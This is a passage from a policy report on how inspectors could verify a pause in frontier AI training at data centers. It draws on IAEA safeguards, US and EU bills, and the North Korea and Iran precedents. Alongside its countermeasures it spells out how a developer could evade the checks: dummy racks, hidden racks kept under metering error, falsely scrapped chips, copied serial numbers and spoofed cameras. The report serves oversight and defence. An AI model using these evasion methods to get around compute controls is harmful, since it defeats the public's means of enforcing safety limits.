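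The organizers' access was limited to 360 hours a year. A resident inspector who worked a day shift five days a week would be on site for about 2,200 hours a year, and a post staffed around the clock would be occupied for 8,760. Both would be takings unless an exception applied.

For a camera, the closer precedent is *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982), about a New York law that made landlords let a cable television company attach its equipment to their buildings. The Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small. A camera that the inspectorate owns and bolts to the developer's wall would seem to qualify. The opinion distinguished laws that make owners install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors, so a pause statute could require the developer to buy and own the cameras. The inspectors would then have to make sure the developer had not tampered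 with them.

A taking is lawful if the government pays compensation. Compensation for an office and some brackets would be small compared with the value of a data center, so the more serious danger is a lawsuit that delays the inspectors' arrival.

The government would owe no compensation if an exception applied. Under the most useful exception, described in OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the government can demand access in exchange for a benefit if the demand has an "essential nexus" and "rough proportionality" to the underlying regulation. Justice Breyer, in dissent, feared that the ruling would endanger ordinary health and safety inspections. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the government may require such inspections as a condition of permits and licenses, according to Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*. The majority's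 examples included inspections of nuclear material.

NRC resident inspectors therefore have a firm legal basis. Nobody may run a nuclear plant without a license, and NRC rules require license holders to give residents free office space and the same access as regular employees. A license to run very large training clusters could carry similar conditions. The inspection would be closely connected to the license, and two residents with a set of cameras would probably be proportionate at a site with 7,000 racks.

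Developers would object that using their own computers is an ordinary right of ownership, not a benefit granted by the government. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court rejected the argument that permission to sell raisins was a special benefit. The Court distinguished an earlier case about dangerous pesticides, so much would depend on whether judges thought frontier training was more like selling pesticides or selling raisins. The government may have another basis for requiring access. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads *Cedar Point* as also allowing the government to require access to avoid a risk to the public. A pause ordered on safety grounds would fit that reading even without a license.

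### What the bills of 2026 would allow

As their sponsors and the press describe them, the American bills proposed by early December 2026 would give outsiders access to companies' offices, records and models, but none would give anyone an express right to enter a data hall. None had become law by then.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three federal proposals. The bill's House sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, enforce limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models." Computing power is such an input, so this clause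 might support an order to pause or cap training.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If the provision for evaluators is among the delayed measures, the Secretary could order a halt more than a year before anyone was inside the company to check that it had complied.

Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private verification organizations that the government would license. The July 2026 version, which she has since revised, required the largest developers to give a verifier access to "unredacted materials, records, and assessments at any time," according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. A predecessor, summarized in her office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, had offered only "sufficient access to company materials," which a company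 could have read narrowly. The July wording would arguably cover scheduler logs and purchase records, both of which would be useful in a pause. But the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines the verifier's assessment as a review of the company's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation, rather than a count of its racks.

The July version also let the Commerce Secretary suspend development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. A year-long pause would therefore require both orders and three renewals, each with a new finding of risk. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed, and a developer could argue that the pause had removed the risk.

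Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. This is close to the kind of license that *Cedar Point* favors, but a right to inspect idle racks would follow more naturally from a license to train a model than from approval to release one. Using private verifiers would probably not avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

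California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act on 7 December. It would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt a company's model training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, adds that the bill would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development. If officials ordered a halt, the auditors might be able to check that training had stopped, though from inside the company.

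A bill from State Sen. Josh Becker would make frontier developers publish monthly accounts of how they use computing power, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Inspectors could compare those accounts with their own rack counts and meter readings.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California will allow only registered auditors to carry out covered AI audits from 1 January 2029. These audits include assessments of the systems a company needs to comply with state law, so private inspectors checking a pause ordered by the state might have to register.

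To support inspectors at data centers, any of these bills would need a clause that names the buildings, binds the host operators as well as the developer, and authorizes seals and cameras.

### The European Union's powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, a class that includes frontier models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For evaluations, the Act provides for access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. That access could reveal a great deal about a model, but the provision doesn't mention entering the data center where it was trained.

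EU competition law goes further by letting Commission officials who are investigating a cartel enter a company's premises and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON Energie €38 million over a broken seal at its offices in Munich. A European pause law could include both powers, but it would have to allow seals to stay in place for months instead of days.

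## Counting the hardware and checking the building

Once inspectors can enter, they need a baseline, which is a checked record of the hardware at each site on a given date, because seals and later counts can show only what has changed since then. Compiling and checking this record at Site A would take several weeks.

### The declaration

The developer writes the first version of the record. A useful declaration for Site A would list:

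- every building and room, including offices, storage and basements, with floor plans
- the position, model and serial number of every rack, and the serial numbers of the accelerators inside
- the network layout, including every fiber that leaves a hall
- the power feeds, from the substation or on-site generators down to the racks
- the cooling plant, its capacity and the halls it serves
- spare parts, machines away for repair and deliveries on order

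Nuclear inspections start with a similar document. A state describes each plant on a standard form, and inspectors also use the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* for reprocessing plants as a checklist. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency examines the answers to see whether it knows enough to plan its inspections, and lists the essential equipment, meaning whatever affects what the plant can do. At a data center, that list would include transformers, pumps and large network switches as well as accelerators. The state also has to update the form when it plans a relevant change. An AI developer should have the same duty before it puts up a wall or lays new fiber.

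### The physical count

Where nuclear material stays in intact units, such as fuel assemblies in storage, IAEA inspectors count the units, identify them, measure what they contain and check that nobody has altered them. An inspector could check data center racks the same way, matching each one to its place on the plan, reading its serial numbers, looking inside for accelerators and noting any missing or rewired parts.

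Suppose Site A has 14 halls of 500 racks, and a pair of inspectors needs five minutes per rack. One pair would need about 583 hours to count all 7,000 racks. Five pairs, each counting for six hours a day, would finish in about four working weeks.

The inspectors have to watch for a surplus, which means the site has undeclared machines, and for a shortfall, which means declared machines have gone somewhere else, possibly to a secret data center. The IAEA glossary lists ways to conceal a shortfall, and two of them would work with racks. The developer could install dummies, such as empty cabinets with genuine labels. It could also "borrow" racks that the inspectors have already counted, by moving them into a hall the inspectors have not yet reached.

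To prevent hardware from being moved and counted twice, the inspectors can count one hall at a time and put temporary seals on its doors afterward. Each hall would take about a day and a half. They should count Sites B and C in the same weeks. To detect dummies, the inspectors can choose some racks at random, disconnect them from the network and have each run a calculation that only a full set of working accelerators could finish in time. If the racks stayed connected, a dummy could pass the task to a real rack elsewhere.

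In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that physical inspection was already technically feasible, while chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away. They saw the main obstacle to inspection as political, since governments or companies would have to let the inspectors in.

### Measuring the building

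Inspectors can count hardware only in the rooms they know about. The IAEA looks for other rooms through design information verification, which means checking that a building and its equipment match the operator's plans. The agency does this routinely, and did it 676 times between July 2021 and June 2022, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace.

*Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) describes how inspectors verify the design of a nuclear facility. They confirm the location and outside dimensions of each building, then measure the main rooms and look for undeclared space, including basements and pipe trenches. They also trace how material moves through the plant and note connected pipes, ducts and hallways. At the time, most inspectors used tape measures, laser distance meters, drawings and photographs from earlier visits.

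A laser scanner can do part of this faster. It maps a room out to about 80 meters, and software compares the result with an earlier scan and highlights anything that has moved by a few millimeters. In 2009 the IAEA owned only three of these scanners, and Bean and colleagues estimated that about 30 of its roughly 250 inspectors knew how to use them. Bean and colleagues also recommended ground-penetrating radar for finding buried structures.

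The basic method at Site A is to subtract the combined length of the rooms and walls from the outside length of the hall. Suppose a hall is 200 meters long and 60 meters wide on the outside, but its rooms and walls add up to only 196 meters in length. The missing strip covers 240 square meters. Seventy racks with aisles between them might need about 210 square meters, so a hidden run that breaches the lower threshold could fit behind one false wall.

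Inspectors could not detect a falsely labeled room by measuring it, so they also have to enter every space. Scans go out of date after further construction. The IAEA typically re-verifies a plant's design once a year, but a data center can gain a new row of racks in days, so resident inspectors should repeat the scans more often.

### Following the power, coolant and fiber

A hidden room needs electricity, so inspectors can trace the cables from the substation and look for any that lead somewhere not on the plans. They can also add up the transformers' ratings, because a site that can deliver far more power than its declared racks need might have undeclared ones. However, operators routinely install spare capacity so that one failed transformer doesn't stop the site, and 70 extra racks could easily run on that spare capacity. Inspectors also have to find every generator, because the utility's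 meter does not record power made on site.

As a separate check, inspectors can calculate the heat leaving a hall from the coolant's flow rate and temperature rise. Cooling 70 racks with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would take about 230 liters a second. This method is no more precise than an electricity meter, since an error of a tenth of a degree in the temperature rise shifts the result by one percent, but a developer would have to falsify both sets of readings. The check fails if a hidden room has its own chillers, although those would have to release their heat somewhere, usually outdoors.

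Inspectors can find undeclared machines by tracing the fiber from declared ones. They can follow the cable trays and check that each port on a network switch connects to a declared rack. This would miss a hidden cluster that used its own switches and had no connection to the rest of the site. Staff could run such a cluster by carrying the data in and the weights out on drives.

### A power balance for Site A

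Inspectors can also compare the power a site uses with the power its declared equipment should use, which Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates facility metering as ready for coarse detection because large sites already meter their electricity.

At full load, Site A's declared racks draw 980 megawatts. Assuming cooling and other equipment add 15 percent, the whole site should draw about 1,127 megawatts. If the meters showed 1,200, the extra 73 megawatts could power about 450 hidden racks and their cooling, and the developer would have to explain the difference.

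Smaller differences are much harder to interpret. A 1 percent metering error on 980 megawatts is 9.8 megawatts, the draw of 70 racks. A developer could run 5,040 undeclared accelerators, as many as Site C has in total, without inspectors being able to tell the extra power from a metering error. The expected figure is uncertain too. If the racks draw 135 kilowatts instead of 140, the inspectors' estimate is 35 megawatts too high, which leaves room for about 250 hidden racks. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method is difficult to use in data centers that mix older and newer chips, or AI chips with other computers.

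Metering each hall separately helps if the hidden racks are all in one hall. A hall of 500 racks draws 70 megawatts, so a one percent error there equals only five racks, and 70 extra racks would stand out. The developer could instead hide the same 70 racks by putting five in each of the 14 halls. Whether the inspectors could detect that depends on whether the meters' errors are independent. Independent errors partly cancel when the inspectors add up the halls, leaving a typical combined error of about 2.6 megawatts, or 19 racks. If all the meters share the same fault, the errors don't cancel, and the combined error is again 9.8 megawatts, or 70 racks.

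The pause makes the power balance more sensitive to hidden racks. Suppose the developer switches off 6,000 racks and leaves 1,000 serving customers. The running racks draw 140 megawatts, so a one percent metering error equals the draw of ten racks, provided the meters are as accurate at low load. The meters have to stay in place after a test because it would miss any hidden racks that were switched off while it ran.

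Even a perfect power balance would reveal little about what the declared machines were computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone limit hidden computation only weakly.

### Delivery records and images from above

Purchase orders, shipping documents and gate logs show what the developer bought and where it went. Inspectors should get copies from suppliers and trucking firms as well as from the developer, because the developer could alter its own records. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which owners record their chips' locations and update the entry at every sale. When they wrote, no such registry covered the millions of AI chips already in use, so early inspectors would have to reconstruct much of those chips' history. Records of the developer's purchases also omit machines that another company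 bought and installed at the site.

Inspectors can use satellite and aerial images to check some of the developer's statements before anyone visits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better can show substations, generators and cooling equipment. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were still unfinished. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35.

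Satellite images cannot show racks or chips under a finished roof. Images taken during construction sometimes show where the rows of racks will stand, so inspectors should look for archived images from that period. Power estimates based on satellite images are rough. The research group Epoch AI used Colossus's visible cooling equipment to estimate its capacity at 200 to 500 megawatts, when the published figure was 300. The same relative range for Site A would be about 650 to 1,630 megawatts, so satellites could reveal an undeclared hall or power plant but not 70 extra racks.

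### Identifying a chip

Serial numbers help inspectors keep their lists in order, but they offer little protection against a developer that wants to cheat. The developer could copy the number on a cabinet with a label printer. Software can also read a number from an accelerator, but that reading passes through the developer's own system, which could report a false one. Either method could make a dummy look like a rack the developer had sent elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe basic serial numbers as "not adversarially robust."

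Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each chip an identity that is hard to copy. One way is to store a secret key inside the chip. An inspector's device sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the device checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Another way is to use tiny, uncontrolled variations from manufacturing as a fingerprint. Nvidia's H100 accelerators already contain a key, but Scher and Thiergart could not tell how well it would withstand an expert attack. Someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

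Chips already in use could be fitted with a separate secure processor, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it. In 2024, development was expected to take one to two years, and production and fitting another year. Until something like this is ready, inspectors have to rely on several weaker signs together: the serial number, the rack's position, photographs of its parts and its performance in the test calculation.

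### Spares, repairs and deliveries

A data center's hardware changes even during a count, as technicians replace failed parts and new machines arrive. The IAEA handles similar changes in nuclear material by recording every transfer and then checking the records against a new physical inventory. If Site A starts with 7,000 racks, receives 100 and ships out 40, inspectors should find 7,060 at the next count. Measurements of nuclear powders and liquids always leave some discrepancy, which the IAEA compares with the expected measurement error. Racks can be counted exactly, so even one missing rack needs an explanation.

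Repairs are harder to track because they involve single accelerators. Suppose one in every 200 needs replacing each month. Site A would remove 2,520 a month, enough to fill 70 racks every two months. A developer could report working accelerators as broken and ship them to a secret site. The IAEA glossary lists a nuclear equivalent, in which a plant overstates how much material it has discarded.

Inspectors can require a one-for-one exchange, in which a technician hands over the failed accelerator before taking a replacement from a locked store. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for an unmonitored facility. Parts returned under warranty would need tracking until the manufacturer confirms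 their arrival. New racks should wait in a receiving area until an inspector has added them to the inventory.

### What the baseline allows inspectors to say

The IAEA calls a declaration correct if the listed items are there, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. It strengthened its checks on completeness in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states. The count at Site A is mainly evidence that the declaration is correct, while the measurements, cable tracing and power balance are evidence that it is complete.

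With a finished baseline, an inspector could report that on stated dates her team found 7,000 racks where the developer had listed them, that every rack chosen for testing worked, and that the team entered every room it knew of and found no undeclared accelerators. She should also state how large a hidden cluster the checks could have missed, for example 70 running racks if the power balance was the only check that covered them. She could not tell from the baseline what the machines had computed before she arrived, or whether the developer had moved others away before the first count.

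## Sealing idle machines and watching them with cameras

A baseline starts to go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave the hall. Suppose the developer keeps two of Site A's 14 halls running during the pause and switches off the other 12, which hold 6,000 racks. To report on those racks six months later, inspectors need continuity of knowledge over them. The IAEA maintains continuity of knowledge over nuclear material through containment and surveillance. Containment is a barrier, such as a lid or a wall, that nobody can get past without leaving a sign. Surveillance is watching, usually by camera.

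### How a seal records an opening

To seal a container, an inspector threads a wire or an optical fiber through the parts that must move for it to open, such as the lid and the rim, and joins the ends inside the seal. Seals give no physical protection, and anyone with pliers can cut the loop, but it is hard to close it again so that the inspector cannot tell. A good seal therefore has a loop that shows damage and an identity that nobody can copy.

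The IAEA has used a copper and brass seal since the 1960s. According to the agency, staff first record images of the unique markings on the seal's inner surfaces, including random scratches and smears of solder. An inspector then closes the seal by snapping a cap over the ends of the wire. On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the earlier images. The seal is cheap and needs no power, but it cannot show when someone opened it, and staff can check the markings only after it reaches Vienna. A newer seal of aluminum and polycarbonate has patterns etched into its parts, which an inspector can check on the spot with a handheld reader. The agency planned to expand use of the newer seal from 2023 and eventually retire the copper and brass one.

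The IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes two kinds of seal that use light. The simpler one, COBRA, has a loop of bundled plastic fibers instead of wire, and the seal body holds the fiber ends in a random pattern. To check the seal, an inspector shines a light into the loop and compares the pattern of bright dots with a picture taken at installation.

The electronic seal sends a laser pulse around its fiber about eight times a second and stores the date, time and duration of every opening. In 2011 the agency knew of no way to splice the fiber between two pulses. If someone opens the housing, the circuit erases the secret keys that prove the seal's identity. Inspectors can read the seal remotely and reuse it. The fiber can be more than a kilometer long, and up to 32 seals can share one connection.

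None of these seals reveals tampering if the operator cuts through the back of the container without disturbing the loop, so inspectors have to examine the whole container. For some containers, the IAEA uses a laser scanner that can show where someone has cut the metal and welded it shut again.

### What a camera can prove

IAEA cameras take pictures at intervals shorter than the fastest possible removal, so that at least two frames show the object moving and in which direction. A crew might need 20 minutes to disconnect a rack and roll it away, and a picture every five minutes would catch that. Plugging in a power cable takes perhaps a minute, so inspectors would want a frame every 20 seconds or so. With 20 cameras in each of the twelve idle halls, the system would produce about a million images a day. Software would have to pick out the frames in which something changed, as the IAEA's review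 software does, but there would be few of these in a hall where nothing should move. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras around the world, and these 240 would equal about a sixth of that number.

Each camera signs its pictures by using its secret key to calculate a code from each image. A reviewer checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the image. The camera also encrypts its pictures so outsiders can't view them, and stores copies inside its housing in case someone cuts the data line. Batteries keep it running during a power failure.

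A valid signature shows that the picture came from the camera, but someone may have propped a photograph of a quiet hall in front of the lens. When the handbook was published, the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to detect this. Turning off the lights also spoils the record, so the agency has battery-powered lamps.

### Following one container

When an operator loads spent reactor fuel into a cask, an inspector counts and measures the fuel, watches the lid go on, attaches a seal, and records the seal's number, position and reference image. A camera covers the storage area. At her next visit, the inspector reviews the pictures and examines the seal and the cask. If everything is in order, she accepts the earlier measurement without opening the cask. When the operator needs to open it, she checks the seal before cutting it, then has to keep watching until a new seal is on because there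 is no other surveillance during that time.

A broken seal raises doubt about whether fuel is missing, and the IAEA says the final way to settle that doubt is to verify the material again. This is difficult and expensive with spent fuel, so the agency normally uses two devices on it. They have to work on different principles, as a seal and a camera do, so that one trick or fault cannot defeat both. If each device independently missed 5 percent of intrusions, only 0.25 percent would get past both. Two identical seals might share a weakness and both miss the same 5 percent.

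The case for two devices is different at a data center because a recount can show that the racks are still there, but not whether they ran while the seal was open. Recounting a hall of 500 racks would take the five pairs of inspectors from the baseline about a day and a half, which is tolerable, but inspectors have more reason to avoid a gap in the record than that time alone would suggest.

### Where to put the seals

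No one has yet sealed a data center for an AI pause, so the figures in this table are rough estimates. They assume two doors on each rack, two breakers for every ten racks, eight doors and hatches in each hall, and five minutes for a pair of inspectors to fit each seal. They also assume that five pairs work six hours a day.

| What inspectors seal | Seals for 6,000 racks | Time to fit them | Maintenance | Restarting |
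|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack doors | 12,000 | About 33 working days | Each repair breaks only one rack's seals | Slow: thousands of seals to check and remove |
| Power breakers, locked off | 1,200 | 3 to 4 days | Most repairs can go ahead with the power off | Hours to restore power, longer to test the machines |
| Network switches, powered off | Depends on the layout | Days | Racks can keep running separately | Hours if the fibers stay plugged in, weeks if crews have pulled them |
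| Whole halls | 96 | Under 2 hours, after a search | Any entry opens the seal on all 500 racks | Minutes to open the doors, if the power is still connected |

Shutting down the software takes less than an hour in each case, because training jobs can stop at a checkpoint. The power has to come down more gradually. Twelve halls draw 840 megawatts, so the developer would need to agree on the timing with the grid operator.

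A seal on a rack door shows whether anyone has removed or swapped the accelerators inside, but not whether they are computing, because a rack can run with its door shut. Sealing is also laborious, because the 12,000 seals required are more than two fifths of the 27,900 that the IAEA verified worldwide for 2021. One electronic loop could run through all the handles in a row, but then repairing one rack would mean opening the seal for the whole row.

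A breaker sealed in the off position is direct evidence that the hardware is idle. Racks usually have two power feeds, so inspectors have to seal the breakers on both. The hall should also have a camera, because the developer might still run a temporary cable from another circuit. The coolant pumps need a separate power supply to keep running while the racks are off, since standing liquid can corrode the pipes or grow bacteria. For a long pause, the operator might drain the racks instead, but refilling them would add days to the restart.

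Sealing the hall takes the fewest seals, but inspectors must treat the walls, ceiling, raised floor and cable openings as part of the barrier. The exits must open from inside in case of fire, and they still can because a seal doesn't lock them. For Site A, the best combination is probably sealed hall doors, sealed breakers and cameras inside. A cheater would have to deceive the cameras and either defeat the breaker seals or bring in another source of power. Individual racks then need seals only in halls that mix idle and running machines, and the developer can avoid most such halls by moving its permitted work into two halls.

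### Cutting the links between racks

The racks that serve customers will keep running during the pause, but inspectors can make them much less useful for large training runs by slowing the network between them. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising checks. In their example, 128 chips keep fast links among themselves but have only a slow link to everything else. They think this would require physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the developer's code.

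The method works because training has to move far more data between racks than inference does. Suppose each rack holds a copy of a model with a trillion weights, and each training step produces a two-byte correction for every weight. The rack must then send two terabytes after every step, which would take more than 18 days over a link of 10 megabits a second. If the same rack produced 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for users, at four bytes each, it would send 3.2 megabits a second, so the link could carry text, though images and video would need more bandwidth.

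A developer could reduce the traffic by compressing the corrections tenfold and exchanging them only once every 500 steps. If a step takes ten seconds, the racks would compute for 83 minutes and then exchange 200 gigabytes. At 10 megabits a second, the exchange would take nearly two days, and the run would still be impractical. At one gigabit a second, it would take 27 minutes, and the developer would lose only a quarter of its time. The limit therefore has to be low, and inspectors would have to lower it further as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training, which spreads a run over weakly connected machines, among the main difficulties for verification.

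A rack cut off from the others can still train smaller models. A single rack would need more than 340 years to do the example run of 100,000 accelerators for three months, but adjusting an existing model can take far less computing. Isolated racks could also contribute to reinforcement learning by generating attempts and sending them to a training cluster elsewhere. The attempts are text, so they would fit through the slow link. The racks would need new weights from time to time, which someone could carry in on a drive. Inspectors would still have to check what the running racks are doing.

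Inspectors could apply the limit by having crews unplug the fast fibers, but the thousand running racks have 72,000 of them, assuming one link per accelerator. It would be quicker to power down the central switches that join the racks, seal their breakers and leave a separate slow network in place. Inspectors would then need to confirm that no other fast path exists, and they could use the fiber tracing done for the baseline to do so.

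### A repair in a sealed hall

A coolant sensor in an idle hall detects a leak one afternoon. The developer tells the resident inspectors and asks to enter the hall at nine the next morning. The request lists the technicians, the row of ten racks and the parts they want to bring.

Before anyone opens the door for a repair, a resident inspector reviews the camera images since her last check and downloads the electronic seal's log. She also compares the second, passive seal with its reference image and looks over the door frame. If she did these checks only afterward, nobody could tell whether any damage came from the repair or from an earlier break-in. She then removes the seals and goes in with the technicians while the cameras keep recording.

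The technicians replace a hose and two accelerators damaged by the leak. The resident inspector records the serial numbers of the parts going in and out, and the damaged accelerators go to the locked store. The crew needs power to test the repair, so she opens the breaker seals for that row only and has the network cables unplugged. Running ten racks for half an hour uses 15 accelerator-days, a trivial fraction of any serious training run, but she records the figure.

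For the recount, the resident then checks all ten racks in the row against the baseline, which takes a pair of inspectors about 50 minutes. She also walks the hall to confirm that the other 490 racks are in place and examines a few of them at random. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data center inventories should cover memory, storage and networking hardware as well as chips. With such an inventory, the resident could also notice a new network card that gave a rack an undeclared connection.

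The inspector reseals the breakers and the door with new passive seals, resets the electronic seal, takes reference images and checks that the cameras still have a clear view. Both sides sign a record of the times of opening and closing, the old and new seal numbers, everyone who entered, the parts exchanged and the computing done in the test.

When machines are repaired at night, the developer's staff could close an electronic seal themselves, and a resident inspector could check it in the morning. The IAEA accepts similar help, but it lets an operator either apply seals or remove them, not both, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*. An operator who did both could open the container, tamper with the contents and apply a new seal.

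The simplest way to reduce this work is to leave broken machines unrepaired. An idle accelerator doesn't need to work until the pause ends, so crews need to enter only for leaks, fire risks and failures that would spread. In a fire, they should break the seals at once and notify the inspectors as soon as they can. The inspectors would then treat the hall as unverified until they had checked it.

### North Korea in 2002

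North Korea's nuclear freeze is a close precedent for a pause because inspectors were monitoring machines that were supposed to stay idle. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors sealed equipment there and monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which North Korea could have extracted plutonium for weapons.

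In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras, and the inspectors had to leave at the end of the month. The seals had served their purpose, since everyone knew about the breach within days, but nobody stopped North Korea from removing the fuel rods. It announced in 2003 that it had reprocessed them all, and when the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004, he found the storage pond empty.

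When IAEA inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, they had to inspect the buildings again and install new seals. They could confirm that the plant was no longer running, but they could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had made in their absence or where it was. North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

### Iran from 2021 to 2026

Iran had also broken seals openly. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that Iran notified the IAEA and removed seals in 2005 and again, at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2006. The agency's board held an emergency meeting within days of the first removal and referred Iran to the UN Security Council soon after the second.

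Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored workshops in Iran that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal. The cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, but Iran withheld the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency can never restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

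The agency still had access to Iran's enriched uranium until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. It estimated the stock that day at 9,874.9 kilograms, of which 440.9 were enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors withdrew for safety, and Iran then suspended cooperation. A year later, the agency could not give the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the most enriched material, but not what the vehicles carried.

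The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported in November that the Bushehr power plant was still the only site in Iran that inspectors had visited since the 2025 attacks. At the IAEA's board meeting that month, the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

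If inspectors regain access, they can find the declared containers, weigh them, measure the enrichment of the uranium inside and compare the totals with the last estimate. They can also count the centrifuges that Iran shows them, but without a record of centrifuge production since February 2021, they have no total to compare that count with. They would also have to recheck the design of each damaged plant.

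The agency is in an even weaker position at a new enrichment plant in Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. The agency had no baseline for the plant, so it had no continuity to restore.

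A pause agreement can guard fairly cheaply against one of these failures, the withholding of records. Many IAEA cameras already send pictures to Vienna. If Site A's cameras and seals sent their records to the inspectorate every hour, a developer that expelled the inspectors could withhold at most the last hour of existing records.

### Would a gap be worse than it is for uranium?

A gap in monitoring is less serious for accelerators than for uranium, because inspectors can count racks exactly. If all 6,000 idle racks are in place after a gap, and a test shows that they aren't dummies, the inspectors know that none is missing.

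Inspectors know much less about what the racks did between visits. An accelerator that has spent three weeks training a model looks the same as one that was switched off the whole time. Enriching uranium, by contrast, changes its composition, which inspectors can measure, and leaves microscopic particles on walls and equipment. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can tell from single particles whether more than one activity took place. In 1992, such analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared.

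Running a machine leaves faint traces. Storage drives often count their hours of use and the data written to them, but the developer can replace the drives. Chips also slow down slightly as they age, which has helped engineers identify used chips sold as new. But the accelerators at Site A would already have run for months or years before the pause, and no established test could detect a few extra weeks of use. Inspectors would do better to fit each row with a sealed meter that keeps a running total of the electricity used. If they lost access and later found the meter intact, the total would cover the whole gap.

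The weights from a hidden training run are also harder to recover than diverted uranium. If inspectors find uranium that Iran moved, they can measure it and seal it again. But a developer can copy weights to any number of drives, so no search could confirm that the developer had handed over or deleted every copy.

Inspectors can still limit what a gap might conceal, because training takes computing time. The 6,000 idle racks hold 432,000 accelerators. If the work divided perfectly, they could complete the example run of nine million accelerator-days in about three weeks, while one hall would need 250 days. Under the lower threshold, a run on 5,040 accelerators for three months takes about 454,000 accelerator-days, which all twelve halls could complete in about a day. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total of unverified accelerator-days. A half-hour repair test would add very little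 to it, but a day without verification across the site might be enough for a breach. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar argument, in which a data center's operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

Inspectors could also check the utility's own electricity readings, if it kept them. With 1,000 racks running and 15 percent more for cooling and other equipment, Site A should draw about 161 megawatts. If the utility's meter showed no more than that throughout the gap, and inspectors could rule out generators on the site, most of the idle racks must have stayed off. The developer might still have run some of them in place of racks that should have been serving customers, so inspectors would also need the customers' usage records.

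The IAEA sets targets for how often it must verify each kind of material, and it considered its check of Iran's highly enriched uranium overdue after two and a half months. At a site as large as Site A, inspectors would have to notice a gap in monitoring within hours. Brundage suggests in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, minutes or even seconds, though he adds that the most dangerous activities may take months. If he is right, a developer could make the fast changes during a gap too short to matter for a large training run.

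## Checking machines that keep running

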